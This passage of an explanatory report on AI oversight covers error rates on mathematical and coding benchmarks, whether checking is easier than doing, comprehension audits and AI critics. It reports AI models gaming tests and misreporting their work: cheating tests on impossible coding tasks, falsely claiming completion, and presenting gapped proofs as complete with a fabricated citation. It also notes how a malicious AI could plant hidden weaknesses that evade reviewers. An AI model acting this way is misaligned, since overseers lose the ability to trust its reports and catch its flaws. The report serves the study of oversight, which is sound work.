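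In the third round, in October, the organisers deducted marks for wrong answers, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than to submit a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores for correctness:

| System | Correct | Not correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
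| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, failed to solve 70% of the problems. But only 40% of the answers it submitted were wrong, and it submitted a bad proof for only 20% of the problems. Someone who needs the theorem cares about the 70%, while someone who has to read the proofs cares about the 40%. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many problems but submitted three bad proofs to Siege's two.

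OpenAI's public model answered five problems correctly in June and seven in October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed, and with ten problems a difference of two could easily be chance. The problems are also harder than a random sample of those mathematicians need solved. Before the second round, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several public models for half an hour each, and none of the ten they kept had been solved. Error rates on the lemmas mathematicians need in everyday work are probably lower.

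Aletheia's other large test shows how much the question matters. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which a public database listed as open. They then sorted the answers in stages:

| Stage | Answers | Share of gradable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
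| Passed by Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | |
| Clear enough to grade | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem as meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

The first three rows narrow down the 200 answers, of which 137 were flawed and 63 were correct. Fifty of the 63 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask. In most of these, Aletheia had read a technical term in a legitimate sense that differed from the database's convention. In others, the database or the original paper had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

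Of the 13 that remained, eight had solutions in the literature. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised it settled an Erdős problem. The final literature search reduced the number of new solutions from nine to five, and Liu now counts four. Feng and colleagues found the search harder than checking the proofs.

The error rate for the same 200 answers is 68.5% if the proof only has to be valid, 93.5% if it also has to settle the intended problem, and 97.5% if the solution also has to be new. Dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give a success rate for Aletheia's answers, because nobody graded the 488 cases in which its verifier passed no answer.

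A system can also have a low success rate but produce very few wrong proofs. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. An answer counted only if the proof assistant Lean accepted it, so the 66 failures left no convincing but false proofs for a person to read. At First Proof, the same model solved 70% of the problems, but its three failures looked like proofs until experts read them.

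### Code

Most coding benchmarks ask a model to fix a problem in an existing program and then run tests on the result. The rate that comes out mixes the model's errors with those of the tests:

measured failure rate = (share wrong × catch rate) + (share right × false alarm rate).

Suppose that 10% of a model's fixes are wrong, and that the tests catch 70% of the wrong ones but also reject 10% of the right ones. The measured failure rate is then 7% + 9% = 16%, and more than half of the rejected fixes are correct. A perfect model would still appear to fail 10% of the time. The tests also miss some wrong fixes, which make up 3% of all fixes.

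This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of this kind for a long time. OpenAI audited part of it and concluded in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers models' scores. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores, and the two effects don't cancel out predictably.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which an agent works alone on a real issue in an open-source project. The grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the program. These criteria include style and the project's conventions. A solution fails if it has any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive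 rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark. If a set of tests passed 30% of bad fixes, an 81% reduction would lower that to about 6%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 of FrontierCode, which Cognition released in October 2026. This was the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. A lower score here than in older SWE-bench Verified results isn't evidence that models have got worse at programming, because a maintainer can refuse code that works. The original FrontierCode reported a pass rate and a separate score, so 49.1% doesn't necessarily mean that half of the fixes failed.

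### References

A paper can have sound mathematics and unreliable references. In the second round of First Proof, referees reported missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 proofs. At least 11 of those were among the 17 that passed, because the rules barred referees from rating a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. On one problem, ProofCouncil's proof followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, including the labels, but did not cite it.

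By the third round, a single model's rates of correct mathematics and adequate citation had diverged. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were mathematically correct, but only four had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations. A user who knew only the correctness score would check too few of the references.

These error rates are per paper. One bad reference among thirty is enough to mark a paper as faulty, so the rate per reference could be far lower. The rates also combine missing references with references to theorems that don't exist. A missing reference is unfair to the person whose work is left out, but every statement in the paper may still be true. Citing a nonexistent theorem can invalidate the whole proof.

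### Tasks that cannot be done

Some tasks have no correct solution, and the only right answer is to report that. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures for two models that were current in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures can't be used to rank the models because they measure different behaviors. A model can cheat and admit it, or lie about the result without touching the tests. Both companies have since released newer models.

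The rates apply only to tasks that nobody could complete, which are a small part of normal work. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, 20 of them impossible, completes the other 980, and falsely reports success on 29% of the impossible ones. That makes about six false reports among 986 claims of success, or 0.6%. A manager who checks 50 of those claims at random has about a 26% chance of including at least one false report. If the manager suspects which 20 tasks were impossible, checking the success claims for those tasks would find all six.

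Unfinished work is more common than impossible work, and a model can misreport it in the same way. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro described one second-round proof as complete and unconditional, although its central step relied on a misquoted result. Another, from Momus, was labelled a partial solution at the start but mostly read like a full one.

### What drives the differences

Difficulty has the largest visible effect on error rates, but the problems that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for AI. In the second round, the failure rate on research problems ranged from zero on problem 7, which all four systems solved, to 100% on problem 4, which none did. Problem 4's author had needed about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. Problem 6 had taken its authors four or five months of serious effort, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it essentially flawlessly for $11.

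How close a problem is to published work seems to matter more. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems did best on problems whose structure resembled known results. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting the proof in Schwartz's paper, a proof that had taken Schwartz about four years of intermittent work. Users who don't know the literature will therefore find the error rate hard to predict, and they are the most likely to need help.

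Work in which each step depends on earlier ones should go wrong more often as it gets longer, but the First Proof results don't show whether it does. The organisers allowed human solutions of up to eight pages in the second round and twelve in the third, yet the best systems did better in the third. The models had improved between rounds, and nobody ran the earlier models on the third-round problems.

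Spending more also improves accuracy. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra by itself cost $36 and failed on three problems, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and failed on one. An error rate therefore describes a model together with its harness and budget, and buyers should not expect the same accuracy from a cheaper setup.

Bowkis and colleagues, following Jan Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, to fuzzy ones, such as working out what a research paper implies. A fuzzy task may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically wrong.

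Whether a task is crisp affects the errors a model makes, as well as how easily people can count them. A developer can reward a model automatically when its code passes tests or Lean accepts its proof. No program can judge whether a paper gives fair credit or explains its main idea well, so training has to rely on people's opinions or a substitute for them. If those opinions are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the mistake.

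The third round fits this account. Thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Even ProofCouncil, which got nine out of ten answers right, received a negative average score for exposition on a third of its responses. But we can't tell from a benchmark why a model writes badly. The developers may have put less effort into exposition, or the referees may have been stricter about it.

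### Whether confidence marks the errors

A checker could save much time if a model's confidence fell wherever it was wrong. Researchers call stated confidence calibrated if claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone does not locate errors. If 90 of 100 claims are right, a model that gives every claim 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a checker find the ten wrong ones. A second model gives 80 of the claims 98% confidence and the other 20 58% confidence. It is also calibrated, with 1.6 errors expected in the first group and 8.4 in the second, so a reader who checks only the 20 doubtful claims can expect to find 84% of the errors.

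The models in the first round of First Proof were closer to a third kind, which sounds confident in every answer. They gave confident proofs of all ten problems, and eight were wrong, so their tone didn't help distinguish the correct proofs from the wrong ones.

Aletheia's verifier did better because it held back 488 of the 700 problems, but fewer than a third of the gradable answers it passed were technically correct. It caught at most 78% of the wrong answers (488 of 625), and that figure assumes that everything it held back was wrong.

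At least five of the 22 proofs that failed in the second round included a statement that they were partial or had a gap. One of them, ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4, made real progress and included an explicit statement that it did not prove the main result. The summaries of the referees' reports mention no such statement in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failed proofs. OpenAI's prompt for that model included "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which may have made it less likely to disclose a gap.

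Scoring can encourage honesty. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and a blank scores zero, a system with a chance *p* of being right gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. Under the third round's rules, Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Humanize, built on a model with freely downloadable weights, faced the same penalty and submitted ten answers, all with major errors. So the incentive helps only if the system can tell, at least roughly, when it is wrong. Siege's result is encouraging but rests on ten problems, and nobody knows how many of the five declined problems it would have got right.

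The text of a proof may be a better guide than its tone. Referees in the second round repeatedly found that AI proofs covered routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest one, sometimes with a citation or a phrase such as "standard arguments". In at least seven of the 22 failures, an important claim relied on a source that did not support it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at problem 4 derived the answer in one easy step from a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

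A checker with an hour could therefore reasonably start by finding the hardest step and looking up whatever it cites. This will produce false alarms, since one of ProofCouncil's correct proofs also described results from recent papers as "standard". It also takes some expertise. In ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed proof of problem 5, the cited result existed but held only "almost everywhere", and the proof needed it to hold everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating that error.

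### Work that nobody can grade

Every rate so far comes from tasks that somebody could grade, and people chose those tasks partly for that reason. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, limits it to the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and framework are already settled. Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

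Even when a batch contains both gradable and ungradable work, the error rate on the gradable part puts only loose limits on the overall rate. Suppose an AI-written report makes 100 claims, and experts can grade 60 of them and find three wrong. The error rate is 5% on the gradable claims, but it could be anywhere from 3% to 43% for the whole report, because the other 40 claims may all be right or all be wrong. The range was narrower in the Erdős study. Only 12 of its 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, so the share of technically correct answers must lie between 30% and 35%.

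Narrowing a wide range requires assuming that the ungraded claims resemble the graded ones. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for research on AI safety. A grader can check whether an experiment's code runs correctly more easily than whether a model that behaves honestly in the experiment will also do so in use. Training on human approval removes coding mistakes more reliably than mistakes about how a model will behave in use. Ungraded claims could also contain fewer errors than graded ones, since benchmark designers look for problems that current models fail to solve, and many ungraded judgements may be easier.

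People eventually settle some of these questions. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that it took an experiment in 1887 and the theory of relativity in 1905 to change their minds. People might likewise be able to measure the error rate of a model's judgements about physics, but only decades later. Wrongly judging a powerful AI system safe to release could cause harm before anyone had the evidence to check that judgement.

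## Whether checking is easier than doing

Most methods of scalable oversight depend on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Jan Leike, who has led research at OpenAI and Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, calls this a common theme of such methods in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In steps, the argument is:

1. Some problems are hard to solve, but it is easy to check a proposed answer.
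2. The work that people want from AI resembles those problems.
3. So a checker can keep up with a more capable producer.

"Easy" can mean that something takes little time or that it takes little skill. Anyone patient enough can check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, but checking takes as long as doing the sum. A judge can read a medical opinion in ten minutes and have no idea whether it is right. A checker can keep up with a faster and more capable producer only if checking takes both less time and less skill than doing the work.

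### The case in favour

Computer science has the clearest examples. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Fitting 500 exams into 30 time slots so that no student has two at once can be extremely hard, but checking a finished timetable takes one pass through each student's list of exams. Nobody knows a method that always solves such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that the conjecture is itself an extremely hard problem whose solution people could recognise.

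In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that checking is easier in much of ordinary life too. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His best figures come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

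The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they missed the same mistakes.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claimed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track real quality, and graders can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A model can then learn from a great many graded attempts.

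Verifier's law only partly supports the hope that people can oversee AI by checking its work. If it is true, AI will be least well trained on tasks that are hard to check, which are also the tasks where people most need to catch its mistakes. Wei also suggests making tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests. But somebody has to solve a problem to write its answer key, so open problems don't have one.

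People often delegate work to experts without checking it. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique and relies on the surgeon's training and record. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and observes that people usually combine the two. They often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Delegation to experts is therefore weak evidence that people can judge work from the output alone. Leike himself gives food supplements, which often lack the ingredients or benefits that sellers claim, as an example of a market where buyers can't judge quality.

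### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The researcher John Wentworth argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that examples from NP are a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish. Writing one is trivial, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

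Paul Christiano, another researcher, replied in the comments that people who delegate work can choose what to accept. If they ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one they get does, they can reject it and ask for one that more obviously halts. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't. He also thought that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing one, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if authors faced the same penalty for including an error.

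Christiano's main point was that catching errors with a reasonable probability is different from certifying that there are none. To certify that a program is secure, a defender has to consider every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. But if someone reports a particular weakness, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Christiano argued that confirming reported weaknesses is what matters for delegating work to AI, because other AI systems can search for them and people can check what those systems find.

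Another commenter objected that people could go on fixing reported problems forever without learning that the program was right. They would never be certain, but a search that finds nothing is still evidence. If a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a search would find such a flaw 80% of the time, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 17%. After three independent searches that find nothing, it is below 1%. But if one flaw in ten is of a kind that none of the searches can find, the chance stays above 9% however many searches people run.

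Whether a reasonable chance of catching errors is enough depends on who makes them and how much harm a missed error could do. A person who cheats on 20 tasks, each with a 10% chance of discovery, has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, so someone with a reputation to lose may decide not to cheat. But deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, and if one undetected flaw could cause a disaster, even a 90% catch rate may be too low.

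Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are hard to verify, so the lack of known examples means little. Christiano suggested studying cases where the truth eventually comes out. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. But people wrote those entries, and a more capable AI might hide a flaw better.

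### Four kinds of work

The difference between confirming an error and ruling out all errors matters more for some kinds of work than for others:

| Work | Confirming a reported error | Confirming that there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Multiply the factors | Multiply the factors |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Examine the disputed step | Examine every step |
| Program claimed to be secure | Try the attack | Rule out every attack |
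| Research conclusion | Recheck the analysis, or gather new data | Often no agreed method |

Factorisation is a clear case where checking is easier than doing. Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while, but checking it takes only one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to know how the producer found the factors or to trust the producer.

How hard work is to check depends partly on what the producer hands over. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to verify, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking is easy if the producer also supplies the primes. It is also easy to check that a program halts if its author includes a proof that the checker can follow. People can therefore make some work easier to check by requiring such evidence.

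A proof should be evidence of this kind, and a proof written in Lean is. Mathematicians writing in ordinary prose, however, leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. Reading a proof usually takes much less time than finding it, but it can require much of the same knowledge. For example, once an expert has isolated the "almost everywhere" error from First Proof's second round, a reader only has to look up one theorem to confirm it.

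**A program claimed to be secure** is much harder to check than one that merely has to work. Wei's example of an easy check is a website such as Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which anyone can quickly see is working. But a user can see that photos load without knowing whether a stranger can read private messages. Tests don't solve this, because they leave out some cases. Addy Osmani remarks in *Comprehension debt* that nobody writes a test to check that items don't turn transparent when a user drags them.

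Code can also pass tests without being good enough to use. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave real software issues to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model long out of date. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood.

Leike accepts that adversarial work may be much harder to judge. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer unaware of this trick would miss it. He writes that if code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Confirming reported flaws can also take skill. SRLabs' *AI verification bottleneck*, a security firm's account of its own work, says that experts still have to review almost everything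 AI reports in an audit, to judge whether a flaw is reachable and how much harm it could do.

A research conclusion can be wrong even when its code runs without errors. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. The developers of 83% of them released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Reproducing a run also doesn't show whether it was the best of many attempts. If a method has no effect and each experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent experiments have a 64% chance of at least one. A reader who sees only the successful experiment can rerun it exactly and get the same false positive.

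Some conclusions take years to test. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes tasks that may be unsafe to verify by their outcomes, such as judging whether a powerful AI is safe to release. Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking empirical safety research, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it.

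Some important work resembles the problems in NP, but the resemblance is weakest for security and for conclusions about how an AI will behave, where a missed error could do great harm.

### What a check costs

A skilled engineer with enough time could probably understand almost any single change that today's AI makes to a program. But an agent may make thousands of changes, and nobody will spend a project's whole budget on understanding one of them. In practice, how well people can judge each change depends on how much they can spend on checking it. Oversight therefore gets gradually worse, rather than suddenly failing, as the work becomes subtler or the budget for each change shrinks. Better methods produce more accurate judgements for the same money.

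Suppose reviewers have 100 hours to check 1,000 changes, 20 of which are harmful, and that they catch 20% of harmful changes when they spend six minutes on each change and 60% when they spend an hour. On average, spending six minutes on every change would catch four harmful ones, while spending an hour on each of 100 random changes would catch about one. If reviewers could pick out a group of 100 that contained ten of the harmful changes, spending an hour on each would catch six. A tool that raised the six-minute catch rate to 60% would let them catch twelve by checking every change, but the batch would still be unsafe because eight harmful changes would remain.

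The speed of checking matters as well as its cost, because agents may have to wait for a reviewer's approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people don't need to review every action or understand every computation. Developers can restrict what an AI may do without permission and direct reviewers to the decisions with the largest consequences.

But paying for more time helps only if the extra time improves the judgement. On the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, more reviewers may repeat the same mistake. Checking a sufficiently subtle action adequately could also cost more than the whole budget, in which case it makes no practical difference whether anyone could have understood the action in principle.

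### What it means to follow the work

For the purpose of checking, a person follows a piece of work if they can restate it in their own words, predict what a change would break, and find a flaw planted in it. A person can read every line of a proof or program without being able to do all three.

The usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction shows the difference between these abilities. If the root equalled *a*/*b* in lowest terms, *a* and *b* would both be even, which is a contradiction. Many people could memorise that summary, but a reader who follows the proof can also say why it fails for the square root of 4, which is 2. The step from "*a*² is even" to "*a* is even" has no counterpart for 4, because 2² is divisible by 4 but 2 is not. The same reader should notice if someone deletes "in lowest terms", since there is no contradiction without those words. Planting flaws like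 this also gives a catch rate, which can help estimate how many real errors remain.

How much a person needs to follow depends on what they have to decide. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines adequate understanding in terms of who is understanding what, and for what purpose. It also repeats a warning by Messeri and Crockett (2024) that scientists who use AI can believe they understand more than they do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes having the right information from noticing it and interpreting it correctly. For example, a reviewer may look at the faulty line and still not see what it does.

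People who use AI to write code often don't understand the code it produces. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which beginners succeeded on only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood code from a language model. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises a study in which AI assistance nearly halved the odds that people explained code correctly. Halving the odds would lower an 80% chance of a correct explanation to 67%.

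### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that AI companies should have to show that their staff understand what they are building. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

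Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or development, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one person would need to thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the process. For the findings and their analysis, good familiarity would be enough. Nobody would have to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

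The team would pass, pass with conditions, or fail. One critical gap in understanding would be enough to fail the team. The company would then have to stop developing that piece of work, and hold back any system that depends on it, until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release systems and be forced to withdraw earlier releases.

If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, *n* random audits have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. For 17 audits, that chance is 99% when *f* is 25%, but only 58% when *f* is 5%. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it 60% of the time, the 58% drops to 40%.

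Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's leader says the software leaves it out. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails, since its leader could explain the design but couldn't predict what the software would do in an unusual case.

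In the other case, an engineer got a strange result, repeated the test, and dropped the first run without a good reason. The team passes the audit because the engineer understands what was done and admits the weakness when asked, so passing doesn't mean the research is right.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, in which failures would not stop any releases. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the company, or some 52 hours per audit, not counting initial training and setting up access. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, either the staff understood their work or the audits could have missed gaps. Including a few teams already known not to understand a piece of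 work would help tell which was true.

Bodkin and colleagues have so far measured code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. They take this as a sign of declining attention. But the rate would fall to 35% if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code. The figures cover different groups of people, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that reviewers may be giving the same total attention to more code.

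One objection to the audits is that companies could control the risks in other ways, such as automated checks and strict limits on what an AI can do. Bodkin and colleagues support these measures, but reply that nobody has shown they are adequate without human understanding, and that people also have to understand the control systems' code. A company might still reduce risk more by spending the 52 hours testing the work itself.

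Staff could also cram for an audit, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might be reluctant to fail its teams. The short notice, the follow-up questions and an outside board overseeing the auditors should help, but Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and that there are few suitable auditors. Competition could lead companies to weaken the standard, especially if AI work becomes so difficult that most teams would fail. The proposal would then require those teams to stop, so its effect would depend on whether anyone could enforce this.

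## AI critics that point to the faulty step

A critic is a model asked or trained to point out errors in another model's work. Reviewers who can't read everything could start with the places where a critic has found errors. The most useful critics also give each error's location and a reason, so that a person can check the objection.

### Finding an error and confirming one

The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every positive whole number *n* is false, but a reader checking values in order would not find a counterexample until *n* = 40. The first four results are 43, 47, 53 and 61, all prime. If a critic points out that *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, the reader can confirm this with one multiplication.

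Dismissing a mistaken objection can take longer than confirming a correct one. A correct objection often comes with something that settles it, such as a counterexample, but when the objection is mistaken, the reader has to work out why the step holds. If the critic had said that the claim fails at *n* = 20, where the result is 461, the reader would have to divide 461 by eight primes to be sure that it is prime.

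Even a critic that is often wrong can save time. Suppose one step in a 100-step proof is wrong and a reader needs ten minutes to check each step. Checking the steps in order, the reader takes more than eight hours on average to reach the error. If a critic flags four steps, including the wrong one, and each mistaken objection takes half an hour to dismiss, the reader needs 100 minutes to check all four. But that estimate leaves out the time needed to understand what each step relies on, and the reader still doesn't know whether the critic missed a second error.

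### From step labels to critics

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions to math problems. A model trained on such labels was better at picking correct solutions out of many attempts than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, writes its objections in words. To train it, OpenAI had contractors put bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic alone.

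In the same year, Tyen and colleagues found that language models often could not locate an error in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. *ProcessBench* (2025) found that existing models trained to score steps did worse at finding errors than general models simply asked to criticise a solution.

The prompt for a critic can be short. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a standard version that asks for the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. A stricter prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to pretend it knows little mathematics and not to fill any gaps. The model has to quote a few sentences, analyse them and move on until it has covered the whole proof. This should make it harder to skim the difficult step, where referees often found that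 AI proofs lacked detail.

*FaithSieve* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable, and scores the verdict separately from the location. The two scores can differ widely. A critic that rejects every proof and picks a step at random would, on a set of flawed ten-step proofs, get every verdict right but only one location in ten on average.

### How OSVerify works

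OSVerify, which a group at Stanford released in October 2026, is the system mentioned earlier in which one agent proposes errors and another sorts them, with a cap on false alarms such as 5% of valid solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes the procedure:

1. A model cuts the solution in two at a sensible place and then cuts each half in two, unless a piece is already too small to divide. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping texts.
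2. For each text, a proposer lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It also sees the full problem and solution, because a step can look wrong when it is read without its context.
3. A validator takes one objection at a time and rules it not real, minor (real, but the solution stands) or substantial (enough to invalidate the solution).
4. The validator repeats each ruling 16 times, and the share of "substantial" rulings becomes the objection's score. The solution gets the score of its worst objection and fails if that reaches a cutoff.

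Suppose a proof draws three objections. The validator judges the first to be substantial in 2 of its 16 rulings, the second in 5 and the third in 15. The proof's score is 15/16, which is above the cutoff of 12/16, so the proof fails. A person can then look at the third objection, which caused the failure.

Using the worst score makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. But each objection adds a chance of a false alarm. On one test set, the proposer raised about 3.4 objections per solution. If the validator wrongly upheld 5% of the objections to valid proofs, a valid proof with that many objections would have about a 16% chance of being rejected.

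Models seem better at judging a proposed error than a whole solution. On research-level proofs, the same model scored 0.90 when judging proposed errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The next table compares the catch rates of OSVerify and simpler methods that use the same model, when each method may reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The solutions come from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition; Hard2Verify, a set of hard problems; and First Proof. Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, gives the size of each set.

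| | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and valid solutions | 58 and 50 | 163 and 37 | 59 and 35 |
| One judgement of the whole solution | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 such judgements | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The single judge's results are zeros because it rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions, so it could stay within the cap only by accepting every solution. The zeros don't show that it caught no flawed solutions. OSVerify caught 86% of the flawed Putnam solutions and voting caught 41% with about the same amount of computing per solution, so extra computing alone doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage.

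How much a checker helps the experts who read what it passes depends on how rare valid solutions are. If one candidate in twenty is valid, an expert with no checker reads 20 candidates for each valid one. With the First Proof catch rates and a 5% false alarm rate, the number falls to about 14 with voting and 9 with OSVerify, so most of what the expert reads is still wrong.

These catch rates are probably somewhat too high for both voting and OSVerify, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same solutions they tested on. There were also only 35 valid First Proof solutions, so a 5% cap allows just one false alarm (one is 2.9%, two are 5.7%).

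A separate validator also helps other critics. Pseudo-formalization, a method that divides a proof into self-contained blocks and checks each one, could not catch any flawed Hard2Verify solutions by voting without also rejecting a valid one. When OSVerify's validator checked the errors that pseudo-formalization found, the combination caught 92.6% of flawed solutions without rejecting any valid ones.

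### Eleven preprints from OpenAI

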